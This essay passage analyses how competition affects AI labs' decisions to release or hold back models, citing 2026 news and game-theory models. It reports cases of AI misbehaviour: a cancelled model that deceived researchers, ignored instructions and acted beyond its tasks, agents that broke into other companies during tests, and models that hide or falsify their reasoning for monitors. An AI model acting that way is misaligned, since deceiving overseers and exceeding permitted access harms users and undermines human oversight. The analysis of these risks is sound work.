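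OpenAI visibly slowed down, but Anthropic, its closest rival, did not publicly follow. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic had said in a 186-page report that it would not need to pause if it followed the safeguards described there. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, a firm follows when it sees the danger as high enough. Anthropic may have judged the danger from its own models to be lower, or it may have valued the chance to gain ground. Its public statements support the first explanation, but it would have made the same statements in either case.

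OpenAI had reasons to slow down other than fear of a catastrophe. Its agents had attacked another company, which exposed it to lawsuits and bad publicity. Several of its senior safety staff had recently left. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, said more researchers would leave if OpenAI didn't pause. A company that loses its researchers also falls behind, so competition for staff can push it to slow down even when competition for customers pushes it to move faster.

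### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, OpenAI then confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra at all because the model had not met its safety standards. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (2026) notes that this was the day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, when a company would usually most want something new to show. It was also the day before OpenAI signed the White House Accord.

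In *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, Gangwar (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report on why OpenAI cancelled the model. In tests, the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI had planned to launch it in October and expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help.

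This is good evidence that a leading company will sometimes give up a release when its rivals are close. But the sacrifice was smaller because OpenAI already had new products on sale. It had launched GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks earlier and two more GPT-6 models the week before.

Customers don't want an assistant that lies about what it has done or opens their apps without permission, and they would blame OpenAI for one that did. The harm from GPT-6.1 Astra would have fallen largely on OpenAI and its customers, so it would not drop out of the company's decision as a shared disaster does in Tan's model. The cancellation therefore doesn't show what OpenAI would do about a model that pleased its customers but carried a small risk of catastrophe for everyone.

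Outside experts welcomed the decision, but in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford said that such choices should not depend only on a company's voluntary process. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, and found it peculiar that anyone would debate whether to release it.

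### Holding back a release but not the model

A company that cancels a model's release can still use the model internally. In August, Anthropic described a system called Model 2, which it used heavily for coding, autonomous tasks and generating data but had no plans to release (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). Anthropic said it routinely trains exploratory models that it never intends to sell, so Model 2 may not be a case of restraint.

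AI companies can benefit greatly from using their own models internally. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks* reports that by May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic added to its own software. A company that keeps its best model to itself gives up sales, but it may develop the next model faster while its rivals have nothing to copy. Holding back a release may therefore protect its lead.

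Using a model only internally may not be much safer either. Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI warns that companies often run their strongest models internally without the safeguards they apply to public versions (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). OpenAI deliberately left safeguards off in the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic's models were also running without their usual monitoring when they broke into three companies during tests.

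Two later steps went further than holding back a release. In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says it now requires a model to pass an alignment evaluation, a check on whether it behaves as intended, before anyone uses it internally. Anthropic told Axios in November that it had delayed the pretraining of a recent model to allow for more security work. Pretraining is the first stage of building a model, so delaying it also postpones every later use, inside the company as well as outside, which makes it a more meaningful pause than a cancelled launch. But Anthropic mentioned the delay when answering criticism from employees, and it did not name the model or say how long the delay lasted.

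### Calls to slow down

In September 2026, Amodei published an essay calling on companies to slow frontier AI development. *"Models Too Powerful to Release"?* (Liu, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, summarizes his proposals as common safety standards, independent evaluation, limits on the speed of development and closer coordination between companies and governments. Altman and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the developer xAI, supported him. Anthropic's head of alignment wrote that development was quickly becoming too fast "for us to keep safe".

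Fortune (2026) reports that Marks, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic that month, said companies continue anyway because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. He also said that senior employees were the most worried. Every company can believe that its rivals are less responsible, even though some must be wrong. In Tan's model, a developer who fears less responsible rivals hurries more as the possible disaster gets worse.

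By November, many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted that their companies could safely release their strongest models. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates spoke to Mills, and some feared that executives would choose profit over safety. They said that the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us".

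If models can hide what they are doing, a developer learns less from testing, and one in a race may respond by testing less. In the earlier invented example, a developer with a 5 percent monthly risk of being overtaken tested for 2.8 months and released its system with a 17 percent chance of failure. If testing reduced that chance only half as fast, the developer would stop after about two weeks, with a 29 percent chance of failure. A developer with no rival would keep testing, because in that example it loses nothing by waiting.

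Liu notes that some of the public see the warnings as a kind of boasting, since a company that calls its model too dangerous to release is also calling it powerful. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield told the Science Media Centre that the more AI companies talk about slowing down, "the less change we see". A company risks little by saying it would slow down if everyone else did, and a shared slowdown would benefit whichever company was ahead.

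Disclosures that help a rival are harder to dismiss. On November 22, Pachocki published his proposal for common limits along with some of OpenAI's internal measurements of how well its models predict text. On his scale, where lower is better, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and models began to make breakthroughs in mathematics and cybersecurity once they scored below 0.8. He thinks a burst of fundamental advances in AI research could come as early as 2027. If every company published these figures for its unreleased models, each could see whether the others were slowing down. So far, OpenAI has revealed part of its own position but hasn't learned where its rivals stand.

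### Other reasons to release when a rival does

A launch close to a rival's is weak evidence of preemption, because AI companies launch things so often that many launches would fall close together even if the companies ignored each other. Suppose a company makes two important announcements a month, on random days. Any given date then has about an 18 percent chance of falling within a day of one of them. With three such rivals, the chance is about 45 percent. However, OpenAI probably did choose to launch GPT-4o a day before Google's conference, since Google had published the date in advance.

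Launches can also cluster because developers use similar equipment. Axios (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reports that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 specialized chips at one site in Texas. Developers buy new generations of such chips from some of the same suppliers at about the same time, so they may finish stronger models at similar times even if they ignore their rivals.

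Investors also influence when companies release models. In early September, OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes them as trying to convince Wall Street that they were growing fast while assuring governments that their models were safe. The need to show growth is a reason to release sooner, while the need to reassure governments is a reason to hold back, even if no rival is about to release a model. Like the hospitals that bought MRI scanners, a company may also hurry simply to win customers.

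The public record is also skewed. Companies announce their own restraint, but it is usually employees and journalists who reveal that a company rushed. If a company quietly skips a test or postpones a launch, the public may never find out.

None of these cases documents a company that released a model early because it expected its lead to shrink. Anthropic's policy comes closest, but it only sets out when the company may stop delaying. Comparing a company's plans before and after it learned of a rival's would provide better evidence. An outside auditor could record each planned release date and the tests due before it, then note which tests the company dropped when a competitor announced a launch.
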